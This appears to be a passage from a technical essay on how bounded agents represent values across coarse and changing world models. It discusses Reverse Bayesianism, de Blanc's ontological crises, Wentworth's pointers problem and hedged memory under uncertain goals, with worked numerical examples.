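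Savage thought such errors were unlikely in practice but could not find a workable test for them. Testing is difficult because the agent can check its small world only against the grand one, which is more than it can process.

### Averaging over the finest states

An economist can reply that values belong to the finest states, and that the agent derives the others by averaging. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats an outcome in this way, as a set of possible worlds that are each described in full detail. The outcome in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome includes every world where it stands there, whatever else is true of that world. If c is a group of merged states, the payoff from action y in that group is

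U(y, c) = Σ g(x | c) U(y, x),

where the sum runs over the states x in c, and g(x | c) is the probability of x given that the state is in c.

In principle, this removes the circularity. The shopper has a value for each grape whether or not she knows it, and her value for red wine is the average of those values. An agent that averaged correctly would also value an ice cream won on a hot day at 3, and its bets would no longer imply the wrong probability.

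But a bounded agent has to calculate the average. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million finest states, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If the payoffs from different attributes add up, the agent needs only one payoff and one probability for each attribute. To rely on this, it would have to know that no two attributes interact, which is itself a fact about the finest states.

Otherwise the agent can imagine a random sample of detailed cases. With 100 cases, the standard error of the average payoff is a tenth of the payoffs' standard deviation, however many states there are. The method is weakest for rare disasters. If one state in a thousand is catastrophic, a sample of 100 misses it about 90% of the time.

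Sampling doesn't help with distinctions the agent has never thought of, because the agent can't imagine cases that differ in them. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø study such agents in their 2013 paper on growing awareness, *"Reverse Bayesianism"*. In their theory, an agent that discovers new possibilities adds states and keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones, just as ordinary learning rules out states and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

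For example, suppose a patient thinks a drug has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of doing nothing, then discovers that it might cause a rash. If the patient gives the rash a probability of 10%, the other two probabilities fall to 54% and 36%, and their ratio stays 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine the 10% or how bad a rash is, so the patient has to settle both some other way.

Mutual information can't measure this discovery either. The patient's entropy rises from 0.97 bits to 1.34, but the change didn't come from a signal about the original two states. The patient could not have calculated the discovery's value in advance, because the prior assigned no probability to a rash.

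An agent can still guess the value of a distinction before learning it. If the shopper has learned to distinguish coffees and cheeses, she may know that finer distinctions are often worth learning. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the two grapes are worth 8 and 2 to her, and that otherwise they are worth the same, she expects to gain 0.6 from learning to tell them apart, which she can compare with the effort. Because her guess rests on experience of similar distinctions, it will be least reliable for an entirely new kind.

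### Translating values into a new model

An agent that replaces its model can lose the terms in which it stated its values. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and which understands temperature through the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

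A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, since the set of possible observations stays the same. De Blanc rejects this because people want an agent to change the world, and its observations are only a proxy for that. He looks instead for a translation between the old model and the new one:

1. One table of probabilities turns each new state into old states, and a second table translates back.
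2. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent translates its state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what each model predicts it will observe.
3. It adjusts both tables to make these predictions as close as possible to each model's own.
4. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it translates into.

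De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The corridor turns out to have five positions. The best translation in ten runs matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It splits the middle position about equally between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

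The translation is less convincing for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four positions. De Blanc's tables would give the new second position a value of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. But the old position was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right. If the agent wanted to be one step from the left end, only the new second position should count, and if it wanted to be two steps from the right, only the new middle one should. The tables depend on what the two models predict and don't reflect the agent's reasons for its goal.

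De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. In this example each table has 20 entries, but for two models with 10,000 states each it would have 100 million. An agent that simplifies its model to save effort could easily use more effort on the translation than it saved.

An agent's values sometimes can't be translated into its model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the objects in an agent's utility function may match nothing in the model it learns. The agent then fails or keeps searching for a match. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist.

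Wentworth considers an AI system that tries to help someone whose model of the world differs from its own. People's values mostly concern things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than raw sense data. The system may predict poorly if it uses the person's model, but a better model may not contain the things the person values. Wentworth sees hope in some cases, because a concept like "tree" picks out a pattern that another intelligent observer would also find useful for prediction.

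He also offers a partial solution to the problem of averaging over too many states. An agent needs to calculate only how its actions would change its utility, not the total. Someone can value the happiness of people they will never meet without estimating it, because nothing they do affects those people. The agent fills in parts of its model only when a decision requires them.

This works well if the agent's utility is a sum over people, but less well if the parts interact. For example, an agent that cares most about whoever is worst off has to know how everyone is doing before deciding whom to help. The agent must also already have some idea of which parts of the world its action affects.

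Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied that no general translation rule should settle these cases from outside. People regularly discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to revise their values when that happens. For the corridor agent, this would mean asking why it wanted the second position. The answer could settle the matter, but only if the agent's values include more than a list of states and numbers.

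### Remembering for a goal that may change

An agent can have clear values at every moment and still not know which values it will have when it uses its model. Suppose it observes two independent attributes, each equally likely to be yes or no, but can keep only 1 bit about them. Later it learns which attribute matters, and scores 1 if it guesses that attribute correctly.

If the agent stores the first attribute exactly, it can only guess the second at random. If the first matters with probability 0.8, storing it is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and storing the second is worth 0.6. The agent can also use its bit to keep a noisy record of both.

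| What the agent keeps | Accuracy if the first matters | Accuracy if the second matters | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first attribute | 100% | 50% | 0.90 |
| The second attribute | 50% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Half a bit about each | 89% | 89% | 0.89 |
| 0.85 bits about the first, 0.15 about the second | 98% | 72% | 0.93 |

The last row shows the best the agent can do. An even split is worth almost as much as storing the first attribute and protects the agent completely against a change of goal. As with other fractions of a bit, the agent can get close to these figures only by encoding many similar cases together. If it has only one binary digit for a single case, it should store the first attribute.

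Hedging becomes less effective as the number of possible goals grows. With ten attributes, each equally likely to matter, spreading one bit evenly across them gives an accuracy of only 68%.

Arumugam and Van Roy prove a related result for models of whole environments. An agent that needs its model for fewer plans and value functions never needs more bits to stay within a given distortion limit. Because their distortion measure is a worst case, removing plans or value functions can't raise it, so any compression that met the limit before still meets it. With the two attributes, an agent that wants no errors needs 1 bit for one goal and 2 bits for both. The second goal would need no extra bits if the two attributes were always equal.

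Uncertainty about goals doesn't by itself undermine the cost-term approach, because an economist can include the eventual goal in the description of the state. The utility function is then fixed, since the agent always earns 1 for correctly guessing the attribute that turns out to matter, and the 0.8 becomes part of the agent's prior.

This works only for goals the agent foresees. If it is certain that the first attribute will matter, it uses the whole bit to store that attribute, and has to guess at random if its goal changes. The approach also assumes that the agent cares today about achieving its later goals. Suppose it wants to know only the first attribute now, but expects to want only the second tomorrow. It should store the first if it maximizes today's utility, but the second if it maximizes tomorrow's. Expected utility doesn't determine which of the two should count.

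If the attributes remain observable, the agent can wait until it knows its goal and then use its bit on the attribute that matters. This is worth 1, which is 0.07 more than the best hedge. Storing the original evidence, for example in a filing cabinet, has the same advantage, as long as storage takes few resources and the agent can find the right file later.
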